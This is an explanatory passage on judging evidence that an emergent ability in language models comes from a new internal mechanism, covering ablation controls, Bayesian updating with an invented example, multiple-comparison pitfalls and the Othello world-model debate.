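The table lists five kinds of evidence for a new mechanism, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rise stays steep under continuous scores, including log-odds | A cutoff in the scoring rule created the jump | Gradual changes in several parts that combine into a steep rise |
| The rise recurs with other seeds | One lucky or unlucky run created it | A steep but gradual improvement that happens in every run |
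| A particular internal change happens at the same time | Only the answer format or the grading changed | A common cause behind both changes |
| Blocking the internal change removes the ability, and supplying it brings the ability out early | The timing was a coincidence | How the model came to learn the computation |
| The account predicts new cases | Researchers fitted the story to known results | Rival accounts that make the same predictions |

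A jump can recur without appearing in every run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that, at some model sizes, a skill may appear in only some of the runs. In that case, a new batch should have about the same share of successful runs, and the internal change should appear in every successful run and in none of the failed ones.

Blocking a computation and supplying one need separate controls, because each can mislead when used alone. Damaging almost any important part of a model lowers its scores, so researchers should also block the same number of other heads and check that unrelated abilities survive. Supplying a pattern may give the model the answer, as in the sentence about Mary and John, so the pattern should come from a case with a different answer.

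A mechanism may also change after researchers have identified it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites cases where different heads took over the same algorithm later in training, and others where induction heads took on another role. Removing the original heads from a later checkpoint might hurt performance only slightly, even though the mechanism was real. Researchers should therefore repeat the removal experiment at several checkpoints.

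A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an account when rival accounts don't imply it too. Nearly every account implies that larger models will do better, so being right about that shows little. It was riskier to predict that a network already able to generalize would lose that ability when trained further on fewer examples, because more training usually doesn't make a network worse at a task it has mastered.

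### Weighing the evidence

To judge how much a result supports a new mechanism, researchers can compare how probable the result would be with one and without one:

new odds = old odds × (probability with a new mechanism / probability without one).

The table works through an invented case that starts with a 20 percent probability of a new mechanism, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Result | Probability with a new mechanism | Probability without one | Updated probability of a new mechanism |
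|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match scores jump | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The rise is still steep in log-odds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Blocking and supplying the computation both work | 0.6 | 0.05 | 95% |

The jump itself is weak evidence for a new mechanism, because exact-match scores on long answers often jump without one. The experiment in the last row is much stronger evidence, because it would seldom succeed if the proposed mechanism weren't there. If it had failed, the probability would have dropped only from 60 to 39 percent, because researchers may fail to isolate a mechanism that exists. The estimates in each row have to take the earlier results into account, since a rise that is steep in log-odds will usually be steep under exact match too.

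A wide search weakens internal evidence. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 384 attention heads. If each has a 1 percent chance of changing noticeably during a given window for unrelated reasons, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will, so finding a head that changed at the right time is almost worthless as evidence. If researchers had named the head in advance, the same observation would have had only a 1 percent chance of occurring by accident.

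### Inventing mechanisms and overlooking them

Researchers can posit a mechanism that doesn't exist by reading too much structure into a network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states appeared to represent the board, and it became a well-known example of an emergent "world model". A later study described the same internals as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the model used the board representation to choose its moves. In a safety assessment, positing a mechanism that doesn't exist could give false reassurance. If evaluators look for a particular circuit and don't find it, they might conclude that the model lacks an ability that never depended on that circuit.

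A new mechanism may have formed even if the curve is smooth or the metric could explain the jump. The average loss curve barely changed when induction heads formed, and test accuracy stayed flat while the circuit for modular addition grew. Missing a real mechanism can also ruin a forecast, and an overlooked second circuit may be why forecasts fail in the cases of accelerated emergence.

How much evidence people need also depends on what they plan to do with it. Suppose that failing to prepare for a dangerous ability would be ten times as bad as preparing for one that never appears. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability that the ability will appear is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At that probability, a developer could reasonably start monitoring for a suspected mechanism, long before anyone could justifiably report that it exists.
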